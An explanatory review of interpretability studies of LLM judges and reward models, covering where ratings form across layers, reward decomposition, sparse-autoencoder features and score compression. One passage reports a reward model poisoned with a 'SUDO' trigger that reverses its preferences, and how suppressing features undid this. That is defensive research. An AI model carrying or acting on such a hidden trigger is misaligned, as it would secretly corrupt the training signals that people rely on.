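Minimal pairs of good and bad texts show which components carry a judgment, but the texts differ in many ways at once. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang followed the effect of a single known error. They used two language models that other researchers had fine-tuned as judges, Themis (built on Llama-3-8B) and Prometheus (built on Mistral-7B). Both have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and rated news article summaries from 1 to 5.

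GPT-4o inserted one error in each summary and listed the tokens it had changed. Four kinds of error affected readability: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling, or words or sentences in the wrong order. The other four affected accuracy: a swapped name, a changed number or date, a pronoun referring to the wrong thing, or an antonym or negation that reversed the meaning. For each kind, Vasava and Jiang drew 200 pairs of intact and damaged summaries in each of three rounds.

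They then patched activations from the intact summary into the run on the damaged one. The effect of an error moved through the network roughly as follows:

1. In layers 0 to 5, MLPs at the changed word registered the change. This happened for every kind of error.
2. Attention then related the word to other text. For a wrong preposition, the effect spread to the next two or three tokens. For a swapped name or number, it stayed on the changed token in the middle layers, which would fit a lookup of the correct fact elsewhere in the article.
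3. Around layers 13 to 15, attention carried the result to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating.
4. In later layers, MLPs at that last token turned the result into a rating. The logit lens showed almost no probability on any rating token until about layer 22, followed by a steep rise centred on layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus.

The final MLP gave the rating its largest push in Themis but pushed against it in Prometheus, where the probability of the lower rating peaked at around 0.5 near layer 30. Prometheus also moved information to the last token over a wider range of layers than Themis did.

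Vasava and Jiang also switched off each of the 1,024 attention heads, one at a time. In Themis, layers 10 and 11 contained 30% of the heads that clearly affected the rating, about five times their share of all heads. Some of these heads pushed towards the lower rating and others towards the original one, so the outcome depended on the balance between them. The other 70% of the influential heads lie outside these two layers, although the researchers say that this narrow band implements the verdict. In Prometheus the influential heads were less concentrated. Layers 10 to 15 contained 40% of them, about twice those layers' share of all heads.

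Factual errors lowered the ratings more than language errors did. Themis's rating settled at 2 after a swapped name or a reversed meaning, at 4 after a tense error, and at 3 after the other five kinds of error. Prometheus gave a 1 for a swapped name or a reversed meaning and a 4 for most of the others. This ranking is sensible for summaries, although the study had no human severity ratings to compare it with.

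The ranking covers only the errors that the judges reacted to. Vasava and Jiang dropped pairs in which the expected score moved by less than 0.05, because patching can't recover a difference that small. Only about 25% to 40% of pairs with readability errors and 50% to 70% of those with accuracy errors remained, so many planted errors had almost no effect on the score. The study doesn't show where the process fails when a judge misses an error.

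On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the rating again appeared at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. However, both datasets are English news, and the prompts were fixed.

### What does fine-tuning a judge change?

Most of Themis's rating process was already present in the Llama-3-8B base model, before any training on evaluation data. When Vasava and Jiang ran the same experiments on the base model, attention carried information to the last token at about the same depth as in Themis. The rating also appeared just as abruptly, but at layer 28 instead of layer 26.

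The base model and Themis differed most clearly in the earlier MLPs at the last token. Below layer 15, the MLPs' average effect on the rating was 0.056 in the base model and 0.010 in Themis, where 1 means full recovery of the intact summary's rating. Above that layer, the effects were similar, at 0.131 and 0.151. (The article gives 0.125 for Themis here, but that is its figure for swapped names alone.) Fine-tuning thus seems to have separated the stages more cleanly, with the MLPs contributing less to the rating before attention has delivered its result, and to have moved the final decision two layers earlier.

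Fine-tuning also made the judge more sensitive. The base model changed its rating for only about 39% of the damaged summaries, while Themis did so for many more. Apparently, a language model can turn an evaluation into a digit before it is trained as a judge, and fine-tuning mainly adjusts that ability. The comparison doesn't show whether judge training in particular caused the changes, because ordinary instruction tuning might have similar effects. Testing an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B that had never been trained as a judge would help separate the two. Vasava and Jiang also didn't run a matching control for Prometheus.

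### Does the rating appear suddenly or gradually?

In essay scoring, a rating seems to form more gradually than in the jump at layers 25 and 26. Zuo, You and colleagues (2026), in *From Texts to Scores*, trained probes on the activations of eight language models as they processed essays from two English collections and one Portuguese collection. Information about an essay's quality emerged gradually across the layers, and probes could still read it under different prompting strategies. Linear probes did nearly as well as nonlinear ones, so most of this information was encoded linearly.

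The two findings are compatible because the methods measure different things. A probe can detect quality in any linear form, while the logit lens detects it only once its representation points towards the rating tokens. A model could build an assessment over many layers and convert it into a digit near the end, in which case the lens would show only the conversion. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found causal evidence that the decision forms before a lens can read it. They could flip a typical pairwise verdict by patching at 58% of the network's depth, but the lens recovered the verdict only at 91%.

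The probes transferred partly between essay questions with different scoring rubrics, so they detected some information about general quality and some specific to the question or its rubric. This is consistent with models sharing part of an evaluation across tasks and building the rest for each task. But all the essays required scores, so the result does not show that models also use the shared part when they give yes-or-no answers.

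Zuo and colleagues also identified individual neurons whose activity correlated strongly with essay scores and which responded to targeted intervention. These neurons tended to lie in deeper layers for longer essays. The depth at which a rating forms may therefore depend on the length of the text, so layer 26 may not be a fixed location even within one model. Vasava and Jiang's stable figures come from short summaries.

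### Judges that write before they score

In both causal studies, the rating was the first thing the model wrote. Themis and Prometheus were prompted to output only the number, and the prompts from Feldhus and colleagues ended with "Rating:" or a similar cue. Many current judges write out their reasoning first, and the process may be quite different for them because the decision can form over hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the text already written.

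When a judge writes out its reasoning before rating, the rating token may do little more than copy the conclusion. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rating distribution narrows after written reasoning, which is consistent with this. Researchers who trace the last token of such a judge might find a circuit that copies the conclusion and miss the evaluation itself.

As with the lake sentences, the form of the question affects what more recent judges conclude. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied fact-checking, where a judge could return "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "insufficient". On one set of claims with conflicting evidence, four judges picked a side in 21% to 48% of cases, although the prompt explicitly told them not to. When Xu asked in a fresh context whether the evidence was two-sided, the two judges with valid results recognised the conflict in about two thirds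 of the cases they had got wrong. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it cannot show whether the judges had represented the conflict when they gave the original verdict.

Written reasoning may make a judge's scores more consistent with its pairwise choices. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares the two, and counts them as consistent if the judge chooses the answer it scored higher. When the prompt told judges to skip the explanation, consistency generally fell on easy pairs, even for many strong models. On hard pairs, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly. Reasoning could help by giving the score and the choice a common written basis, but the experiment doesn't test this.

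To study these judges causally, researchers would have to intervene on the reasoning as well as the activations. For example, they could give a judge one response with the reasoning it wrote about another, and check whether the score follows the response or the reasoning. They would also need larger models. The two causal studies used open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, but many of the strongest judges are proprietary, so outside researchers can't edit their activations. The five models that Feldhus and colleagues tested already differ so much that a circuit found in one is a poor predictor of the circuit in another.

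## How does a reward model turn a response into one number?

Researchers know the last step of a reward model's scoring in advance. The score depends only on how far the final activation h extends along the reward direction w, so researchers can split the score into parts. In an LLM judge, they have to search for the place where the rating forms.

### The reward as a sum

Because every layer adds its attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream, the stream at the last token ends up as

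h = e + Σ (a_i + m_i)

where e is the embedding of the last token, and a_i and m_i are the attention and MLP outputs of layer i at that token. Putting this into r = w · h + b gives

r = w · e + Σ (w · a_i + w · m_i) + b

Every term is a single number in units of reward. A model with 32 layers has 64 of these terms, two per layer, plus the embedding term and the constant b. When we compare two responses to the same prompt, b cancels, and so does the embedding term if both texts end with the same token. The difference in reward is then the sum of the differences in the 64 layer terms.

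Late MLPs usually contribute the most to the better response's lead. In one pair of responses that Nadaf analysed in Skywork, the last MLP contributed 5.60, the one before it 1.90, and the one before that 0.91. For both Skywork and ArmoRM, the last MLP was among the top ten contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of three categories.

Before applying the head, Llama-style models divide h by its overall size s and multiply each entry by a learned constant. Researchers can fold the constants into w, but not s, because it depends on h. The sum stays exact for a given response if every term is divided by s, but changing any one component then changes s and rescales all the others. Nadaf's software skips this step when it computes contributions, so its figures are approximate.

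### When does the preference appear?

Stopping the sum before the last layer gives a provisional reward. For each pair of responses, Nadaf recorded the first layer at which the gap between their provisional rewards reached half its final size. If the better response finishes 6 ahead and its lead first reaches 3 after layer 29 of 32, the preference appears at a relative depth of about 0.91 (29/32).

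| Category (pairs) | Skywork, depth | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (200) | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity (95) | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Helpfulness (200) | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety (200) | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |

Skywork's preferences appear late in every category, while ArmoRM's appear earlier and vary much more from pair to pair (the ± figures are standard deviations). Nadaf interprets this as a sign of ArmoRM's 19-objective head.

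The way ArmoRM was built makes that explanation doubtful. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took a finished reward model with a single head, froze its layers and trained only a new head on top, so the layers that Nadaf examined never adapted to 19 objectives. The measure may also be unstable when the final gap is tiny, because small fluctuations can then cross the halfway mark early. In the table, ArmoRM's measured depth rises in the same order as its final gap, which is consistent with this instability, but four categories are too few to confirm it.

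An assessment that appears late along w may already be present in earlier activations, in a direction that the head doesn't read. In LLM judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram could flip a typical verdict many layers before the logit lens recovered it. Skywork's 0.90 may likewise mark the point where the network moves a finished assessment onto w.

### Do large contributions have large effects?

The components with the largest contributions are not necessarily the ones that determine the score. Nadaf tested this with activation patching. For one pair of responses in each of three categories, Nadaf ran the model on the better response and replaced one component's output with its output on the worse response. Nadaf did this for each of the 64 components and ranked them by how much the reward changed. If contributions predicted these changes, the rank correlation between the two would be close to 1.

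In Skywork, it was −0.445 for helpfulness, −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety, with a mean of −0.256. In ArmoRM, the values were −0.282, 0.125 and 0.075, with a mean of −0.027. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the first layer's MLP had the largest effect, 30.31, while the late MLPs with the largest contributions had almost no effect.

There are good reasons for the two measures to differ:

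- **Indirect effects.** Suppose an early MLP marks a response as a refusal without writing anything along w, and a later MLP reads the mark and adds 5 to the reward. The contributions are 0 and 5, but patching either component could change the reward by 5.
- **Redundancy.** If several components carry the same information, later layers can make up for the loss of one.
- **Normalisation and nonlinearity.** A patch changes the size s and the attention patterns of later layers, so its effect need not be proportional to the vector it replaced.

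Nadaf attributes the weak effects of the late MLPs to redundancy. That can't be right for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the head come after it. Replacing its output at the last token should change the reward by roughly the MLP's contribution.

The patching procedure is a more likely explanation. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the worse response is shorter, the procedure never reaches the last token of the better one. The head reads only that token, so patching the last MLP would have no effect. The procedure probably also exaggerates the effect of the early layers. It replaces the first MLP's output for nearly every word of the response with the output for an unrelated word at the same position in the other response. The resulting change of 30.31 is almost five times the average gap between good and bad responses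 in that category, which looks more like the effect of garbling the text than of removing the model's preference.

The negative sign of Nadaf's correlations is weak evidence, because Nadaf compared contributions at one token with patches across a whole text, and each correlation comes from a single pair. A fairer test would patch only the last token, in hundreds of pairs. The warning against reading contributions as causes still holds, because it follows from how the network works. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) similarly concludes that, for features inside language models, a stronger statistical signal need not go with a larger effect.

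The result of another of Nadaf's experiments mostly follows from the formula for the reward, although it looks like causal evidence. Nadaf derived directions for six concepts, such as agreement and confidence, by averaging the difference in activations between texts with and without the property. Adding more of a direction to Skywork's activations raised the reward almost linearly. By default the software adds the direction at the final layer, where adding a vector v changes w · h by w · v whatever v represents. The slope should therefore be proportional to the cosine between v and w, and slope divided by cosine is indeed between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts. A more informative result is that confidence and hedging, which are near opposites, both align positively with the reward (cosines of 0.26 and 0.25). The two directions probably share something that neither label describes.

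### Splitting the reward into features

Contributions by layer locate the reward in the network, but they don't identify which properties of the response earned it. For that, researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ z_i d_i + c

Each d_i is a fixed direction called a feature, z_i is how active that feature is on this input, and c is a constant vector. The dictionary has many more features than x has entries, but training makes almost all the z_i zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature then responds to one recognisable property, such as an apology or a piece of code.

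If x is the final activation, multiplying both sides by w splits the reward in the same way:

r ≈ Σ z_i (w · d_i) + constant

The number w · d_i is the amount of reward per unit of that feature. Nadaf derives this formula but leaves the experiment to future work. The reconstruction of x is never perfect, so some of the reward would stay unexplained.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed this error by building the autoencoder into the reward model. Their model, SARM, works as follows:

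1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using the last token of each sentence in 50 million text sequences. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.
2. They discarded the upper half of the language model and attached the autoencoder's encoder to the middle layer.
3. They froze the encoder and trained the remaining layers and a linear head on about 80,000 preference pairs.

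The reward is now exactly Σ z_i w_i, where w_i is the head's learned weight for feature i. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, while a full-sized Skywork model scored 71.8, so the design did not reduce accuracy.

The sum is exact, but the names of the features are much less certain. GPT-4o wrote each name after reading passages that activated the feature. It named one negatively weighted feature "Harmful actions and advice", which fits the sample passages about card theft and deleting evidence. But one of the three sample passages for "Ethical considerations", a positively weighted feature, is the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." That feature may therefore partly detect polite endings.

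The researchers tested the feature most closely associated with safety by multiplying its weight by a constant and scoring the RewardBench 2 responses again. Rewards for good responses to safety prompts went up, while rewards for all other responses barely moved. This shows that the feature is active mainly where its label suggests. But the comparison group mixed bad responses to safety prompts with every response to other prompts, which could hide a rise in rewards for the bad safety responses. Nobody checked the other features' labels this way.

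An outside test of the labelling gave poor results. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, retrained SARM on two preference datasets, had an LLM label its features, and asked an LLM whether new examples fitted the labels. The correlation between these answers and the features' values was only 0.063 on one dataset and 0.162 on the other. Removing a feature changed the preferred response in about 1% of the examples on which it was strongest. A low figure is expected when up to 192 features are active at once, but it means a single named feature rarely explains a verdict. The test used one training run per dataset, and the team was promoting a rival method.

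*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders differently. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses ready-made autoencoders for it. Liu, Li and colleagues picked the 128 features that were active more often on good responses than on bad ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. They then measured the activation along these 256 directions and trained a small nonlinear network to turn the measurements into a score. Because the network is nonlinear, the score is not a sum over features, and no feature changes it by a fixed amount.

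Their own comparisons suggest that the choice of features matters little for accuracy. These are the results with Gemma-2-9B, in percent:

| Input to the head | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| All activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions came within 3 points of the selected ones, so information about preferences must be spread widely through the activations. The selected features did slightly better than the full activations when the reward model filtered training data for another model (79.9% against 78.7% on safety). Liu and colleagues looked up the features' names in a public database, where two are named "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". They did not intervene on the features to test whether these names describe what the features do in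 SparseRM.

Causal evidence is better for groups of features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports an experiment on four existing reward models, each with newly trained autoencoders. The researchers altered pairs of responses until a model preferred the wrong one, for example by adding a sentence that called the worse response helpful and safe. They then suppressed the features that had become more active. In a model poisoned so that the word "SUDO" reversed its preferences, suppression restored the right answer in 95% of a set of conversations about harmful requests, with almost no loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. In a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model, suppression undid 44% of the reversals caused by paraphrasing, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 83% to 60%. Either the suppressed features also contribute to correct judgments, or the lost accuracy comes from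 replacing the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. *SteerRM* (2026) applies the same idea to features linked to formatting.

People can misread what a feature represents even when it separates two groups cleanly. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on activations from high-reward and low-reward reasoning. Its features separated the two groups well, but most of them tracked the form of a completed solution rather than the quality of the reasoning. An autoencoder trained without the reward did not separate the groups at all.

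### Heads with several objectives

People name the objectives in a multi-objective head. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained ArmoRM's head on responses that already had ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Each of the 19 objectives has its own direction w_i and score r_i = w_i · h. A second network, the gate, takes only the prompt as input and gives each objective a weight g_i. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

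Suppose a response scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. If the gate weights helpfulness at 0.9 and safety at 0.1 for a maths question, the combined score is 0.74. If it weights them at 0.3 and 0.7 for a question about weapons, the combined score is 0.38.

Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple λ_i of the verbosity score from each. They chose λ_i so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The final reward is

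R = Σ g_i (r_i − λ_i r_verbosity)

Since every r_i is a projection of h, this is the same as R = w(x) · h, with

w(x) = Σ g_i (w_i − λ_i w_verbosity)

ArmoRM's gate gives each prompt x its own reward direction w(x), which both responses in a pair share. Researchers could compute w(x) and split ArmoRM's reward exactly, one prompt at a time. Nadaf instead used a plain average, which ignores the gate and counts verbosity in a response's favour, whereas ArmoRM subtracts it. Nadaf's ArmoRM results therefore describe a score that the model never outputs.

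ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the single-head model whose frozen layers it uses scored 83.6. The new head had extra training data, but its only input was the activations from those frozen layers. Those activations evidently contained useful information that the old reward direction did not capture.

Other reward models learn their components from plain preference pairs. They have several linear heads, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt. These experts don't necessarily specialise. Wang, Mu and colleagues found in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) that ordinary training of a five-expert model produced almost equal weights for every prompt and experts with similar scores. When training also penalised even weights and similar experts, on average 85% of the prompts for which the router weighted an expert most heavily came from one subject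 area, such as cooking or fiction, up from 61%. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

A high weight shows which prompts an expert handles, but not which responses it prefers. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, the same group therefore measured each expert's contribution to the gap between two responses A and B:

contribution of expert k = π_k(x) · [r_k(A) − r_k(B)]

Here π_k(x) is the router's weight for expert k, and r_k is that expert's score. The experts' contributions add up to the whole gap, as the layers' contributions do. On the examples where an expert's contribution was largest, the expert ranked the two responses in the same order as the full model 93% of the time, compared with 78% on the examples where its weight was largest. Removing the expert reversed the model's ranking in only about 8% of cases for both sets of examples.

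Some reward models use a nonlinear head, which has no reward direction even for a single prompt. *BaseReward* (2025), a reward model for text and images, performed best with a two-layer nonlinear head and worst with a linear one. With a nonlinear head, the layers' outputs still add up to h, but the reward is not a sum of their separate contributions.

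## Why do judges' scores cluster on a few values?

A reward model can give almost any two responses different scores because its output is a real number. An LLM judge usually has only five or ten possible ratings, and in practice it uses only some of them. This crowding of ratings into a small part of the scale, known as score compression, produces many ties, so the ratings often don't show which of two responses is better.

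### How often do ratings tie?

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured score compression in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, using 5,000 prompts from a public preference dataset. Each prompt had two responses, one of which GPT-4 preferred. Twelve open judges with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, three of them fine-tuned for judging, rated each response on its own, on both a 1–5 and a 1–10 scale. The researchers sampled ten ratings per response at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the judge's choice of token.

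The judges often gave the same response different ratings on repeated draws. The most common rating for a response accounted for 70% to 80% of draws in the most stable judges and only 40% to 50% in the least stable. But the ratings stayed within a narrow band. On the 1–10 scale, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, and two of the strongest judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8.

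The researchers reported strict agreement with GPT-4, where the preferred response must score higher, and lenient agreement, where a tie also counts. The difference between the two is the share of ties. These are the judges with the highest and lowest strict agreement on the 1–5 scale, in percent of pairs:

| Judge and scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Rejected response higher |
|---|---|---|---|
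| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

The longer scale halved InternLM's ties but apparently revealed few real preferences, since its right and wrong answers rose by almost the same amount (17.4 and 17.8 points), as they would if the ties had been broken at random. Llama's right answers rose by 11.1 points and its wrong ones by 4.3, so many of its ties evidently hid a real preference. Some ties may also be correct, since GPT-4's labels mark one response as better even when the two are about equally good.

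### Crowding at the top and in the middle

Other judges crowd their ratings towards the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* tests this on a screening exercise for cognitive impairment, in which a patient draws a clock and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The test set had 597 drawings, about 100 for each score, and the prompt described all six levels. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. The pattern was stronger in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

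Any imperfect rater will sometimes err towards the middle, because a wrong score for a drawing that deserves a 0 can only be too high. A vision model the researchers trained on such drawings erred towards the middle on 25.6% of them, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5.

GPT-5's errors also look different at the two ends of the scale. At the bottom, it gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that deserved one and to only two drawings that deserved a 1, so it could tell the two levels apart but gave 0s too rarely. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 that deserved a 4, so it was not separating those levels. The audit interprets both errors as a tendency to avoid extreme scores, but that alone would not explain the errors at the top. A judge that recognised the best drawings but avoided 5s would still give more 5s to the drawings that deserved them.

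Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. Removing the medical terms from the prompt, in case they were making the model cautious, made its scores worse.

Whether ratings cluster in the middle or near the top probably depends largely on what the judge is rating. The clock set had as many terrible drawings as perfect ones, while preference datasets consist mostly of competent answers written by language models. A judge that avoids both ends of the scale would therefore give mostly middling ratings to the clock drawings and mostly high ratings to the preference data. When most of the material is good, the most common rating is often one step below the maximum.

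The quality of the material can't be the whole explanation, though. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, had judges rate translations from 0 to 9 for several language pairs. The distribution of human scores varied by language pair, but the judges' ratings peaked around 8 for most pairs. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would give one judge the same prompt and scale with several sets of responses that differ only in how many are good.

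### Do judges favour certain digits?

A judge might print 8 so often simply because it is biased towards that digit. Language models do show such biases. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) reports 75,600 requests to six models for a random number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, made in seven languages and at six temperatures. The models often gave nearly the same answer every time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, considered using dice, coin flips and the digits of π, but still tended to give similar numbers.

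Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, used this habit to correct a judge's ratings:

1. They asked the judge for a random number on the rating scale, using ten differently worded prompts, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each rating y. This average is P_random(y).
2. They compared it with U(y), the equal probability that each rating would have in a truly random choice: B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y). B is negative for ratings that the judge favours and positive for those it neglects.
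3. When the judge rated a real response, they added B to the logit l(y) of each rating before turning the logits into probabilities: P_corrected(y) = softmax(l(y) + λ · B(y)).

λ sets the strength of the correction, and the researchers chose a value between 0.1 and 1 using examples that people had rated. At λ = 1, the correction divides each rating's probability by P_random and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a judge asked for a random number picks 4 half the time and 3 a tenth of the time. If it rates a response as equally likely to be a 3 or a 4, the correction makes the 3 five times as likely as the 4.

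In a second version, the random-number prompt began with the instructions for the rating task. This considerably changed which numbers the judges chose most often, so those choices depend at least partly on the prompt.

The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100, for five judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The last column shows results for contextual calibration, an older method that measures a judge's bias by giving it an empty input such as "N/A".

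| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, with task instructions | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of a response | 13.0 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 15.6 |
| Coherence of a summary | 34.4 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 61.9 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 68.1 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 56.3 | 58.1 | 61.7 | 62.8 |

The largest gain, on similarity, comes mostly from Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 7.5 to 47.0. The other four judges improved by about 2 points on average. The correction seems most useful for judges that perform poorly without it.

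The correction barely helped with helpfulness scores. People gave the top score of 4 most often, but four of the five judges put most of their probability on 3. The judges seldom picked 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction raised the probability of 3 even further. Asato and colleagues attribute the result to the models' limited ability. It also suggests that a preference for the digit 3 did not cause the clustering on 3.

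Digit preferences distort some judges' scores, but they are a poor explanation for why ratings usually cluster just below the top, because these judges favour other digits. When asked for random numbers without task instructions, Llama and Prometheus leaned towards the top of the range, Qwen and Mistral towards 1, and Gemma towards both ends.

### Does training make judges lenient?

Sato and colleagues suspected that the clustering comes from alignment, the training that teaches a raw language model to follow instructions and write answers people prefer. They compared four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after alignment. The raw models' scores were spread out in various ways, while the aligned models' scores clustered around 8 out of 9.

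The paper measures clustering with kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and high when nearly all scores lie close together with a few far away. For English-to-German translations, alignment raised the kurtosis of Gemma's scores from 0.3 to 128. Kurtosis rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset for grammar corrections but in only 15 of 28 for translations, so the effect is less general than the paper's conclusion suggests. Kurtosis can also miss clustering, since it would be low for a judge that gave only 3s and 8s in equal numbers.

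In 24 of the 28 translation combinations, the aligned model's scores correlated more strongly with human scores than the raw model's did, even though the raw models' scores were more spread out. The raw models followed instructions poorly, so part of their spread was probably noise.

Spreading the ratings out afterwards did not reliably help either. Raising the temperature above its default flattened the distribution without improving accuracy. Reweighting the ratings to match the distribution of human scores cut Gemma's kurtosis on the German translations from 128 to 48, but the correlation between its ratings and human scores stayed at about 0.08. Adjusting the score distribution can't separate two translations that the judge hasn't distinguished. Changing the range of the scale worked better, although the best range depended on the model and the task.

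Direct evidence of leniency comes from judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. *Judging the Judges* (2024) models such a judge as giving the right verdict with probability P_c, and otherwise marking the answer "correct" with probability P_+. An unbiased judge would have a P_+ of about 0.5. Most judges scored well above that, such as Mistral-7B at 0.87 and Llama-2-70B at 0.99, but JudgeLM-7B was harsh, at 0.19. These models are old, and the estimates depend on this simplified description of how a judge errs.

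Leniency would raise scores, and because the scale has a maximum, good responses would get similar scores. But leniency can't explain why GPT-5 gave 4s to perfect clock drawings. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* suggests that human raters avoid extreme scores and that models learn this habit from training on human preferences. Neither explanation has been tested directly, which would require training two judges that differ only in their preference data. Sato and colleagues could not identify which part of alignment was responsible because they used public models whose developers had not fully disclosed the training methods and data.

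### What the likeliest rating leaves out

Many ties appear only when the judge's probabilities turn into a single printed number. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two responses:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Response B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.7 |

The likeliest ratings tie, although the judge considers a 5 four times as probable for A as for B.

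In tests by Wang and colleagues, the expected score was more accurate than the most likely rating mostly because it broke ties. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely ratings on a 9-point scale tied in 17% of pairs, and the expected score picked the better response in 72% of those ties. Since a tie counts as half correct, breaking them this way adds 0.22 × 17, or about 3.7 percentage points, to the accuracy, out of a total difference of 4.0 points between the two methods. For Llama-3.1-8B, by the same calculation, breaking ties accounts for 6.7 of 7.1 points.

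A finer scale reduced ties only when the score reflected the judge's whole distribution over ratings. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied in 20% of pairs, slightly more than on a 9-point scale. Expected scores, which average over that distribution, tied in 16% of pairs on the 9-point scale and 3% on the 99-point scale when rounded to the nearest whole number.

Girrbach and colleagues tested the expected score alongside two other replacements for the printed rating. One was the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good. The other was a linear probe on the judge's activations at the point where it is about to give the rating, which the researchers trained on pairs of better and worse responses. This is the average accuracy on ten sets of response pairs, in percent, with ties between printed ratings broken at random:

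| Judge | Printed rating, 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | 74 | 80 | 76 | 79–80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |

The expected score did best for the first three judges and failed for the other two. Prometheus did not follow prompts that asked for only a number or a yes or no, so its next token was uninformative. The researchers attribute Qwen3's failure to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause, which they don't discuss, is that Qwen models split numbers into single digits. A rating of 10 then begins with the token for 1, so a judge about to give a 10 could appear to be giving a 1, the lowest score. A scale that stops at 9 avoids this risk.

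The expected score mainly improved ranking. Girrbach and colleagues also compared the judges' scores for single responses with ratings by people or GPT-4, and the expected score did no better than the printed rating. Llama's average correlations were 0.60 and 0.61, and Phi-4's were both 0.59. But when the judges ranked 22 responses to the same prompt, Llama's correlation with a ranking by GPT-5-mini rose from 0.30 with printed ratings to 0.45 with expected scores. The probability of "yes" was usually close to 0 or 1, so it reflected fine differences in quality less well. Its average correlations were 0.46 to 0.53 for the four judges that followed the prompt.

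### The effect of written reasoning

Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning narrowed the spread of ratings from both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves less information in the expected score. With reasoning, the standard deviation of Llama's ratings for a response fell from 10% of the scale to 6%, and the accuracy of its expected scores on RewardBench pairs fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. Across all the judges and both methods of numerical scoring, expected scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. But reasoning helped the smaller judges when they chose the better of two responses without scoring them.

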